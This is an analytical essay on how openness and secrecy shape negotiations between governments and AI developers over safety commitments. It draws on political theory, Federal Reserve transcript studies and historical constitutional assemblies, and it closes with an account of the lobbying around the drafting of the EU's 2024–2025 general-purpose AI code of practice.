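# Publicity and Public Deliberation in Negotiations over AI Safety Commitments

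## What can be made public in a negotiation, and why it matters

AI safety commitments are promises AI developers make about their own conduct, such as how they will test a model before release, what safeguards they will build in, whether outsiders may audit the work, which uses they will forbid, and how fast they will proceed with development. The highest-stakes promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A commitment may be voluntary or required by a contract or law, but in either case the developer usually negotiates the wording with a government.

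Political theorists use "publicity" to mean the degree to which outsiders can see such a negotiation. Some talks are open, some are private, and some start in private and end up in court or in the newspapers. Political philosophers and bargaining theorists have long asked whether openness improves the resulting rule. Their answers conflict, partly because "public" can mean several things.

### The parties and the documents

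A developer can deal with several governments at once, and with several parts of the same government. A president's office may want a pledge to announce, a defence ministry may want to buy the model, and a legislature may be writing a law about it. Rival companies, researchers, campaign groups and the developer's own staff and investors seldom take part in the negotiations, but they can make a given outcome harder or easier for the negotiators to accept.

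The loosest form of agreement is the voluntary pledge, such as the one seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. No regulator enforces a pledge as such, although US consumer-protection law can treat a false public promise as deception. A contract binds the two parties that sign it. When a ministry buys access to a model, the contract can include the seller's limits on use. A code of practice falls between a pledge and a law. Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's 2025 code for general-purpose AI, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the binding law behind it. A statute binds every developer it covers, with or without the developer's consent.

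These forms differ in how open they are by default. Legislators ordinarily have to publish a bill before they vote on it, whereas a contract can stay confidential for its whole term. A company publishes the text of a pledge because it wants credit for it, but the talks that produced the text may leave almost no record.

### Five things outsiders can see

Suppose a government and a developer are negotiating how many days government testers will get with a new model before its release. Outsiders might know any of the following.

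1. That the talks exist at all.
2. The positions: the company has offered 35 days, say, and the government has asked for 50.
3. The reasons each side gives, such as the time a particular test takes to run or the cost of a late launch.
4. The text on which the two sides agree, with its definitions and exceptions.
5. Later compliance, meaning whether the testers actually got their days and what they found.

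The public can know one of these five things without knowing the next. A newspaper can report both sides' positions without their reasons, and a statute can be published in full while the test results it requires go to a regulator in confidence. Readers therefore learn little from a description of a negotiation as "secret" or "transparent" unless it specifies which of the five it covers, and at what date.

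Information becomes public by several routes, which differ mainly in who decides when. Legal duty is the most predictable. Legislatures publish bills and votes, and freedom-of-information laws let citizens request government documents. Those laws have wide exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) lists trade secrets, defence, international negotiations and competing bids for public contracts among the usual grounds for refusal, and a negotiation over a frontier model could involve all four. An agency may also decline to confirm that a document exists, which US lawyers call a Glomar response, and so hide the fact that talks are taking place. The same entry notes that officials who know citizens may read their files can discuss sensitive matters aloud instead of in writing.

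When a party makes an announcement, it chooses the timing and contents, so outsiders tend to get its own position and its most presentable reasons. With a leak, an insider makes those choices, often one who dislikes where the talks are heading, and the information released may suit neither negotiator. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff must detail a grievance, frequently attaching letters or contract terms, and the defendant must answer it. Both filings are partisan, but each side writes knowing that the other will check its claims. In securities filings, a company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks to its business, which can include a dispute with a large customer or a pending rule. Liability for false statements tends to make these filings more sober than press releases.

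### Bargaining, deliberation and the effect of an audience

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster has written extensively about how openness affects discussion. His *Rationalité et sciences sociales*, a summary of lectures at the Collège de France, names arguing, voting and bargaining as the three elementary forms of collective decision. Bargaining means reaching agreement through offers, threats and concessions, such as "We will take 40 days if you drop the audit clause." Arguing, or deliberation, means reaching a judgment by giving and weighing reasons that others could accept, such as "The test for help with biological weapons takes six weeks," a claim the other side can check.

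The two activities rest on different views of politics. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) describes one in which the aim of politics is the best compromise between fixed and opposed private interests, and the decisive political act is the secret vote. The rival views deny that political behaviour is private in this way. If interests are fixed, public discussion can do little except inform each side about the other, so the setting in which people talk matters much more if they can change their minds about what they want.

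Bargaining power often comes from resources outside the negotiation. In a study of how countries write constitutions, *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), Elster counts troops, crowds, electoral prospects and the ability to hold out among the resources that make a threat credible. A frontier developer has its model and the associated jobs and investment; a government has its purchasing budget and its power to legislate. Using such resources openly looks bad, so negotiators tend to rephrase threats as warnings. Elster calls a statement a threat if the speaker can bring about the outcome, and a warning if the speaker cannot. In Poland's Round Table Talks of 1989, the communist government's negotiators warned the opposition that the Soviets might intervene if reform went too far, which neither side wanted. They took care not to threaten an invasion. A developer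 that says "we will withdraw our model from your market" is making a threat. If it says that the rule will drive investment abroad, it is giving a warning, though it may be able to help make that warning come true.

Elster's best-known claim is that a selfish speaker has to disguise a selfish position with public-spirited reasons, because listeners expect a representative to appeal to some general principle and to argue rather than haggle. He calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The standard example is electoral law, where large parties gain from majority voting and praise stable government, while small parties gain from proportional representation and praise democracy and broad representation. By the same logic, a large developer that can easily afford long testing periods might defend them as prudent, and a small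 one might attack them as a barrier to innovation.

Elster's second step explains why an improvement in vocabulary alone might matter. Speakers who adopt a principle because it suits them look opportunistic if they drop it when it stops suiting them. A developer that said in spring that independent testing protects the public will struggle to dismiss it as a formality in autumn, when its own model is late. People who must keep repeating a principle may also come to believe it, because the gap between what they say and what they think is uncomfortable. Even a few impartial people can lead many others to imitate them out of self-interest, especially when nobody is sure who is impartial. Elster also argues that talk of the public interest cannot all be disguise, because if nobody ever cared about the public interest, nobody would gain anything by appealing to it.

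For companies, the first half of this second step seems stronger than the second half. Journalists and opponents can hold a company to its earlier statements as easily as they can a politician. But only individual people feel discomfort at their own hypocrisy, and a company's public position often comes from lawyers and communications staff who need not believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence from lobbyists against even the first step.

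Under Immanuel Kant's publicity test, from *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it (Kant's word is "maxim") would defeat the action's purpose. The announcement is hypothetical. A developer whose principle was to sign testing agreements and ignore them whenever a rival pulled ahead could not announce it, because no government would then sign. Kant gives the parallel case of a state that considers itself free to break a promise when its survival is at stake. The test still permits a good deal of secrecy. Confidential drafts pass, for instance, because both sides can say openly that they will publish nothing until they have a text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two weaknesses in the test. First, the verdict depends on how broadly the maxim is worded. The police cannot announce the date of a raid,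 for example, but they can announce a policy of surprise raids. Second, passing does not show that an action is just, because a party with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. Kant accepted this second point and meant the test only as a way to detect injustice.

Jeremy Bentham wanted political assemblies to be open to actual spectators. His first reason, given in the chapter "Of Publicity", is that openness compels members to do their duty, since power brings temptations and being watched by the public is the steadiest reason to resist them. In *Vigilance and Confidence*, Bruno reads Bentham as holding that distrust and trust go together, because a public that can check on its representatives has some ground for confidence in them. Bentham also allowed exceptions, and favoured the secret ballot in elections because an open vote exposes the voter to pressure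 from private interests. Bentham's argument for openness fits government negotiators well, since they act on other people's behalf. It fits a company less well, because its managers answer first to its owners, although a developer that declares its mission to be the benefit of humanity comes close to inviting the same scrutiny.

### The temptation to pander

The political theorist Simone Chambers grants much of this but sees a drawback. In a 2004 article summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chambers credits publicity with a Socratic effect, because speakers must give their best reasons, and a democratic effect, because those reasons must appeal to a wide and varied public. But a wide public also rewards what Chambers calls "plebiscitary" reasons, which are shallow or manipulative and chosen to please. The same negotiator may give a narrow, well-developed reason in private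 and a general, nearly empty one in public.

Publicity probably harms discussion of technical subjects more than discussion of most others. Whether 30 days is long enough to test a model depends on which tests the evaluators run and how much access they have to the system, and slogans about winning a race or saving the species can't convey these details. Elster concedes that public debate in general encourages stubbornness, overbidding and grandstanding, even though it drives out the appearance of bargaining. *Secret Government* (2021) goes further, arguing that legislators ought to deliberate behind closed doors.

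Secrecy can also harm deliberation. Negotiators in private have less need to present a proposal as good for anyone but themselves, and Elster expects their talk to drift from discussion towards interest-based bargaining. Pitseys, in *Por que o ideal deliberativo justifica a publicidade*, accepts that openness can damage deliberation but replies that nobody can prove the damage is worse than what happens in closed rooms. That seems fair, because Chambers has identified a real danger, but whether it is worse than the danger of secrecy is a question of fact.

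### Audience costs

Grandstanding does harm mainly because negotiators cannot easily drop their public positions. An audience cost is the harm a negotiator suffers for retreating from such a position. A government may lose votes, and a company may anger its staff, customers or investors. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can benefit from this risk. If the other side can see that the negotiator cannot concede without serious harm, it must either concede or lose the deal, so it can help to make public promises that would be painful to break. Schelling also saw the danger that both sides might do this.

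In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, the political scientist James Fearon (1994) built a formal model of the idea for international crises. At each moment two leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. The model shows that public threats also convey information. Anyone can bluff in private without penalty. *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* explains that when backing down carries a heavy penalty, only leaders who place a high value on fighting will start a crisis, so their opponents learn something from the decision to start one.

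The testing negotiation shows how the binding works. Suppose the company would accept up to 60 days of testing before release and the government needs at least 30. Any figure between 30 and 60 days then leaves both better off than no deal. Measured in days, the company's gain from a testing period of d days is 60 − d, and the government's is d − 30.

Now the company vows in public to accept no more than 35 days, and the government vows to accept no less than 50. Neither vow changes what testing is worth to either side, but a side that signs a deal that breaks its vow incurs an audience cost, c, also measured in days. Assume that walking away keeps the vow and carries no cost. Above 35 days the company's gain falls to 60 − d − c, so it will accept no more than 60 − c. At 35 days or below it keeps its vow and will sign as before. The company's ceiling is therefore 35 or 60 − c, whichever is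 higher. By the same reasoning, the government's floor is 50 or 30 + c, whichever is lower.

| Who has vowed | Cost of retreat | Company's ceiling | Government's floor | Deals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | none | 60 | 30 | 30 to 60 |
| Both | 30 | 35, since 60 − 30 is only 30 | 50, since 30 + 30 is 60 | none |
| Both | 10 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 30 + 10 = 40 | 40 to 50 |
| Company only | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 to 35 |

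If each side would lose 30 by breaking its public vow, both keep their vows, which are 15 days apart, and miss a deal that both wanted. If each would lose only 10, they can still compromise at 45 days, but both break their vows and each gains only 5. The same compromise would have given each side 15 if neither had made a public vow. When both sides face the same loss, a deal is possible only if that loss is no more than 15. At 15, the ceiling and the floor meet at exactly 45 days.

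The last row of the table shows why a side would risk making a vow. If only the company makes one, and the penalty for retreating is 30, the government can get at most 35 days, and even then the company keeps 25 of the 30 days' worth of joint gain. Each side would like to be the only one bound by a vow. A government that expects the company to make one therefore has a reason to make its own first. If each side announces a vow before hearing the other's, they end up with the result in the second row.

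Real negotiators do not know each other's limits, and audience costs change over time. If these costs rise during a confrontation, as they do in Fearon's model, a cost that starts at 10 and passes 15 leaves no possible deal, even though neither side has changed its mind about testing. Warnings are safer than vows because a company that has only predicted harm can sign later without breaking its word. The size of audience costs in practice is uncertain. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes a continuing dispute over whether they exist and how anyone could tell.

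The damage in the example comes from publishing positions before there is a deal. The parties can publish their reasons without committing to a number, and publishing the text after a deal cannot shrink the range because they have already chosen from it. Elster recommends a similar division for constitution-making, with closed discussion in committee and open debate in the full assembly.

Once the parties have signed, audience costs begin to support the rule. Suppose they agree on 45 days of testing and publish the figure. A year later, a rival's launch tempts the company to stop after 25 days, saving 20. The company will keep its word if a visible breach would hurt it as much as a 30-day delay, but not if the harm would equal only a 10-day delay. If outsiders can't tell whether testing lasted 45 days or 25, the company can break its published promise without facing any audience costs.

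## Evidence on openness from central banks, constitutional assemblies and diplomacy

Researchers rarely get to read what people said in private, so it is hard to study whether an audience improves or spoils a negotiation. Comparing open talks with closed ones helps only a little, since people tend to discuss the most difficult subjects in private. The best evidence comes from a committee whose staff kept near-verbatim records of its private meetings without most members knowing.

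### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. All of them join the discussion, but only twelve vote at each meeting. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that no verbatim record was kept afterwards. In October 1993, during a dispute with Congress over the committee's secrecy, members learned that staff had typed up the tapes and kept the transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later applied the same rule to new meetings. Alan Greenspan, then chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

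Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested that warning in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. They recorded whether each participant voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate at meetings between 1989 and 1997. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud, even after accounting for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecasts. Because something other than the transcripts could have changed in 1993, they also looked at formal votes, which the Federal Reserve had published all along. If publishing the discussion was the cause, spoken objections should have become less common while votes were unaffected, and their statistical model showed this pattern.

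The raw numbers are less clear. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) counted voting members' dissents in the same data, excluding 1993.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 | none |
| Opinions given | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Voiced dissents, all voting members | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| Voiced dissents, governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Voiced dissents, regional presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
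| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |

Dissenting votes fell more than voiced dissents did. Meade and Stasavage's claim that publication did not affect votes therefore depends on how well their model accounts for economic conditions. A calmer economy could have given members less to argue about, though Swank and colleagues point out that the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

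Their explanation is that members began to argue elsewhere. If competent experts tend to reach the same conclusion, open disagreement makes somebody look incompetent, so members who care about their reputations will settle their differences before the recorded meeting. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, described the governors' discussions on the day before the full meeting as "a much truer give-and-take". The regional presidents did not attend those discussions, which would explain why dissent fell most among governors. But the numbers are small, and Meyer's account cannot show that these discussions became more important because of the transcripts.

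Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, asked whether publication might also have done some good. Members who expect outsiders to judge them have a reason to prepare better, which economists call the discipline effect, but also a reason to conform. To separate these effects, the researchers split each meeting into the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, and the discussion of policy, in which members react to the chairman's proposal. Using a statistical method that sorts words into topics, they measured which topics each speaker covered and how closely these matched everyone else's.

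The discussion became more scripted after 1993. In the policy part of meetings, the average member used 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Some of the drop in short exchanges may come from the Federal Reserve's decision to edit the later transcripts lightly, and changes in the economy may also explain some of the differences. Hansen and colleagues therefore relied mainly on comparing newer and more experienced members at the same meetings, which removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone there equally, such as a recession. Newer members have less of a track record, so they have more to gain or lose from having their remarks read.

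After disclosure, newer members raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years in the system, a newcomer's use of numbers also rose by an extra 48% of the earlier average. These changes suggest better preparation. In the policy discussion, however, newer members' statements fell by an extra 34% and their questions by an extra 52%. They also covered fewer topics, and their choice of topics suggested less willingness to dissent. Repeating the comparison with a made-up disclosure date in October 1990 showed almost no such effects, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the changes.

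Hansen and colleagues built an influence score, similar to the one Google used in its early ranking of web pages, to weigh preparation against conformity. Members score highly if other influential members later take up the topics they raised. After 1993 newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, including influence over Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. This inference is reasonable but not very secure, because a newcomer who had become good at guessing what Greenspan would raise next would also score well. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

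The two studies agree less than their conclusions suggest. Meade and Stasavage found a general fall in voiced dissent. Hansen and colleagues, using a text-based measure, found no significant change in dissent for the committee as a whole, only a difference between newcomers and veterans. When they used Meade and Stasavage's measure in their own comparison, the result pointed towards conformity but was not statistically significant. It seems safe to say that publication made the discussion more prepared and less spontaneous, but it is much less clear how much real disagreement it suppressed.

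Less disagreement need not mean worse decisions, either. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, studied 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found less disagreement after 1993, especially among governors. They then modelled what each member knew, wanted and hoped outsiders would believe, and used the model to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. Publication made errors more common in booms and less common in recessions, with a net improvement. The main reason was that members hid their leanings towards high or low rates in order to look competent and unbiased, which is close to Elster's argument about the civilizing force of hypocrisy. These results depend on the model, because the study does not observe the right policy directly.

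The Bank of England has tried to use openness to encourage preparation without also encouraging conformity. Schonhardt-Bailey describes a review by Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, that aimed to balance demands for openness against the need for genuine deliberation. Members of the bank's rate-setting committee usually debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting.

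Unlike the central bankers on these committees, who share a task and answer for their own judgement, negotiators for an AI developer and a government have instructions from opposing sides. Delaying publication by five years also removes most of its tactical value, whereas a leaked draft can affect talks the next morning. The findings probably apply best to the technical staff on each side. An evaluator with a professional reputation, for example, may hesitate to admit in a recorded meeting that nobody knows how long a test for dangerous capabilities should take. The retreat to unrecorded conversations should also occur in these negotiations, and such conversations are easier to arrange among five companies than among 19 committee members.

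### Philadelphia and Paris

The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 forbade its members to reveal what anyone said there. It also declined to record how individual delegates voted, after George Mason of Virginia argued that such a record would make it harder for them to change their opinions. The assembly that wrote France's first constitution, between 1789 and 1791, had roughly 1,200 members and met in front of galleries of spectators who cheered and heckled. *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000) compares how the two settings affected arguments and threats.

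At the Philadelphia convention, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said their states would not join a union that could ban the import of enslaved people. The convention agreed that Congress could not ban the trade before 1808, and in return the southern delegates gave up a proposed two-thirds requirement for laws on shipping. The delegates probably would not have made that exchange in public. They also changed their minds often and returned to questions they had already voted on.

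In Paris, speakers appealed to the nation and the general good before an audience that could be dangerous. In August 1789 crowds threatened deputies who wanted to give the king an absolute veto over laws. The assembly soon settled for a power to delay laws, and rejected an upper chamber by 849 votes to 89. Some conservatives also voted against the upper chamber for other reasons, so intimidation can't explain the whole margin. In May 1791 the deputies barred themselves from sitting in the next legislature. This signalled that they weren't seeking power for themselves, but it also meant that the first legislators under the new constitution had not helped write it.

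James Madison, who took the fullest notes in Philadelphia, thought secrecy had been critical to the convention's success. Meade and Stasavage cite this view as an early form of Greenspan's worry. But Madison was not a neutral judge of the convention, and the two assemblies differed in much more than whether they met in public. Philadelphia had 55 delegates, who voted by state in a country at peace, while Paris had more than 20 times as many in the middle of a revolution. Comparing these two cases cannot separate the effect of the public galleries from the effects of the crowd outside or the number of delegates.

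The Philadelphia convention was also closed only until it had produced a text. State conventions then debated the published constitution and could have rejected it. Critics complained that it had no bill of rights, and several states ratified it while asking for amendments, which Congress proposed in 1789. Public debate therefore improved a text that had been drafted in private. A confidential contract between a ministry and an AI developer normally has no equivalent of ratification.

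The slave-trade bargain raises a more serious problem. It was easy to reach partly because the people who would suffer from it had no representatives at the talks. Private talks help participants find terms that suit them all, but the terms may suit them because the harm falls on others. This problem applies directly to talks between a handful of AI firms and a government, since most of the people a badly tested model could harm belong to neither.

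### Lobbyists and laboratory committees

Daniel Naurin, a Swedish political scientist, tested the idea that publicity civilises behaviour by studying business lobbyists. They are a harder case than constitution-makers, who at least claim to act for the public, because a lobbyist's job is to advance private interests. For *Deliberation behind closed doors*, he asked lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm how they would act in a series of scenarios, and compared lobbying letters written under different degrees of openness. The letters had previously been confidential, so they are direct evidence of how companies argue when they do not expect a wide readership.

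Naurin found that publicity's positive force "seems to be overrated". If the theory were right, business lobbyists would argue from self-interest in private letters and appeal to the common good in public ones, but even in private they had to adapt to what officials regard as a proper argument. A plausible reason is that officials need arguments they can repeat to colleagues and ministers, and "this would raise our profits" is of no use to them. The audience that matters may therefore be the official rather than the public.

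This is the most directly relevant study, because frontier developers are companies that lobby. It suggests that publishing their letters on a proposed law would change the tone less than Elster's theory implies. Outsiders might still benefit, since they could check and answer the factual claims in the letters. The result applies less well to a contract negotiation, where the company has something the ministry wants and can refuse to sell on certain terms without finding a public-spirited reason.

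For *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes ran a laboratory experiment, which let them change only the degree of openness, something researchers cannot do with historical cases. They gave committee members private hints about which of two options was correct, and some members' hints were more accurate than others'. Members could talk before voting, and they gained if an observer came to think they were well informed. The observer saw only the committee's decision in the most secret version, the decision and the votes in another, and the decision, votes and discussion in the most open.

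Committee members who all want the right answer should pool what they know and give more weight to the more reliable information. But a poorly informed member who wants to look well informed has a reason to hide doubt. In one study, transparency led members to share and use their information less well, and committees made markedly more mistakes. Participants were still more honest under observation than the researchers' model predicted.

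The experiment gives the clearest causal evidence of harm, but its setting is the most artificial. Participants could not prepare, so the design leaves out the discipline effect that Hansen and colleagues found at the Federal Reserve. Participants also shared the same goal, apart from concern for their reputations. Company and government scientists working out whether a model is dangerous may share a goal in roughly this way, but their superiors do not when they decide who should bear the burden of a delay.

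### Do audiences punish retreat?

The earlier example about testing periods depended heavily on c, the harm a negotiator suffers for breaking a public vow. The political scientist Michael Tomz tried to measure such harm in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Tomz gave American adults a story about one country invading another and randomly varied the US president's response. In one version, the president said from the start that the United States would stay out. In another, the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both, so the only difference was the broken threat.

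Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. It rose further if the president had also taken action, such as moving troops, before backing down. The reaction was stronger among politically active people, and respondents worried most about the country's reputation. Because Tomz assigned the versions at random, the broken threat almost certainly caused the difference. But people may react differently in a real crisis, where the threat is vaguer, the president offers excuses and other news competes for attention.

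In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which the mechanism clearly operated. They give several reasons. Leaders see firm public commitments as imprudent and tend to avoid them. Voters care more about whether the policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier speech. Voters also care about national honour whether or not the leader made an explicit threat, and authoritarian opponents don't seem to read democratic threats as the theory requires.

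These results can be reconciled. Tomz measured what happens after a leader makes a clear threat and abandons it, and Snyder and Borghard found that leaders rarely put themselves in that position. Punishment might be rare because leaders expect it and avoid making clear threats. But that does not answer the finding that voters care mainly about substance. If they do, their reaction to a retreat depends on whether they wanted the threat carried out, and a president who threatens an unpopular war and then backs out may not be punished.

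The same should hold for AI developers, which complicates the calculation in the testing example. Suppose a company vows to accept no more than 35 days of testing and then agrees to 45. Customers who want safe products probably will not mind, but investors who had counted on an early launch will, as they would have without the vow. The 16-point figure does not apply to companies, because neither Tomz nor Snyder and Borghard studied staff, customers or investors, who can resign, cancel or sell without waiting for an election. The observation about vague language probably does apply, since a company's lawyers have at least as much reason as a president to leave a way out.

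### Disputes about a norm

After parties reach an agreement, they may still quarrel in public over what it requires, or one of them may reject it. Political scientists call such open disputes contestation, and they used to disagree about whether it weakens international norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020) that the effect depends on the subject of the dispute. When people accept a norm but argue about its application, meaning whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there, the dispute can strengthen the norm. Disputes over a norm's validity, meaning whether it is right in the first place, tend to weaken it.

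A government that denies that some interrogation method counts as torture still accepts that torture is wrong. Its critics can answer with definitions and precedents, and if they win, the ban on torture becomes clearer. But a government that defends torture as a legitimate way to prevent attacks no longer accepts that torture is wrong. Arguments about definitions won't help its critics, and other governments may feel freer to defend torture too.

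The distinction is less clear in practice, because a party can praise a norm while arguing for an application so narrow that the norm forbids very little. In August 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised in a secret memorandum that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. This was ostensibly an argument about how to apply the ban on torture, but it left very little for the ban to forbid. Because the memorandum was secret, no outside critic could challenge the definition for almost two years. The department withdrew it in 2004, shortly after newspapers obtained it. An argument about application seems likely to strengthen a norm only if people who disagree can take part, which requires them to know that the argument exists.

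Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction transfers fairly easily to AI safety commitments. A company disputes application if it argues that a minor model update does not need a new 45-day test, and validity if it says governments have no business testing models before release. Their evidence on how norms fare after such disputes transfers less well, because it comes from norms with many states behind them, and a widely supported ban can survive one prominent defector. If one of five frontier developers rejects testing, the commitment loses a fifth of its participants, and the other four have a competitor that can launch sooner. Disputes over application are also riskier in a small group without a court or regulator to settle them, since each company can keep using the interpretation that suits it.

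## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–2026

Between September 2024 and July 2025, thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT. They published three drafts and invited comments from about a thousand participants. No other set of AI safety commitments has been drafted so openly. But the experts also met the developers separately, and other participants say they never received the minutes.

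### Why the AI Act needed a code

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and to have a policy for obeying copyright law. Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could harm society on a large scale.

The Act leaves open how much testing is enough. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators added general-purpose AI late in their negotiations and left the duties underspecified, and Europe's usual process for writing technical standards was too slow to fill the gap. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, are more critical in their 2025 investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*. They write that negotiators weakened most of the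 binding duties in a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important protections to a voluntary code.

The code creates no new legal duties, and a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that refuse to sign may also face closer scrutiny from regulators, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

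This arrangement gave developers some bargaining power, although they still had to follow the law if they refused to sign. If no large developer had signed the code, the Commission would have been embarrassed and would have had to judge each company's methods separately.

### Three drafts and a final text

In July 2024, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, invited applications to take part in drafting the code. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening meeting on 30 September. The office chose independent experts from among the applicants to lead four working groups as chairs and vice-chairs. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 account of the process, describes the participants as developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, campaign groups and academics. Participants could comment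 during working-group meetings or in writing within two weeks, and the office also ran surveys on the drafts.

| Text | Published | Weeks since previous text | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | – | Comments and working-group meetings |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 5 | Survey, meetings and provider workshops in January |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 12 | Survey, meetings and provider workshops in March |
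| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 17 | Companies decide whether to sign |

The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, so the final text came about ten weeks late. The longest gap came after the open consultation had ended. Participants sent their last comments at the end of March, and the chairs then worked on the final version in private. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. The chairs needed time to read the comments, but consulting a thousand participants doesn't by itself explain the four-month wait.

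### The workshops for model providers

The chairs held separate workshops for model providers, the Act's term for developers that put models on the market. The first was on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft, and more followed in each round. The Commission explained that providers were the "main addressees" of the code, and it promised transparency about these discussions. Its reason has some force, since developers know things about their own testing that nobody else can supply. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include campaign groups.

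Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their criticism on interviews with participants and on confidential lobbying papers. They found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of a reported list of workshop invitees. About 350 other organisations had no access. Sources told the two groups that the AI Office did not distribute the workshop minutes, although it had promised to.

These other organisations had to use working-group meetings and crowded plenary sessions, where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions in advance, and officials normally considered the ten with the most votes. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants, did not get one, and copied names from the screen to look for allies. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-speech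 organisation Article 19 said officials told the groups there that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it objected that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but most participants could not speak, so the headcount is a poor measure of influence.

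The investigation also questioned the independence of three consultancies the Commission had hired to help run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

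The two groups openly oppose the technology industry, and several of their sources are anonymous. Still, their claims about minutes, muted microphones and participant lists are specific enough that the Commission could have corrected any errors, but it did not reply before they published. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the groups took the matter of the consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They also said the Commission had still not answered them, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The European Commission's announcement of the final text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), credits "input from over 1,000 stakeholders" and counts model providers as one group among several.

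### How discrimination left the list of compulsory risks

Developers of the most advanced models have to test for every risk on the code's compulsory list, and much of the lobbying was therefore about which risks to include. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The second draft made some risks compulsory and others only "for consideration", and it kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the compulsory ones.

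Google and Microsoft argued that it should be optional. They did so in confidential papers to EU member states, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies had used identical wording. The third draft made the change. Campaign groups protested in an open letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern", but discrimination did not return to the compulsory list. The final text names four risks on which every signatory with a model in the most advanced class must work:

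- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The final code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, and to consider threats to fundamental rights when they do. This seems slightly stronger than the third draft, and the protests may have contributed to the change, but developers still decide whether they have found such a risk.

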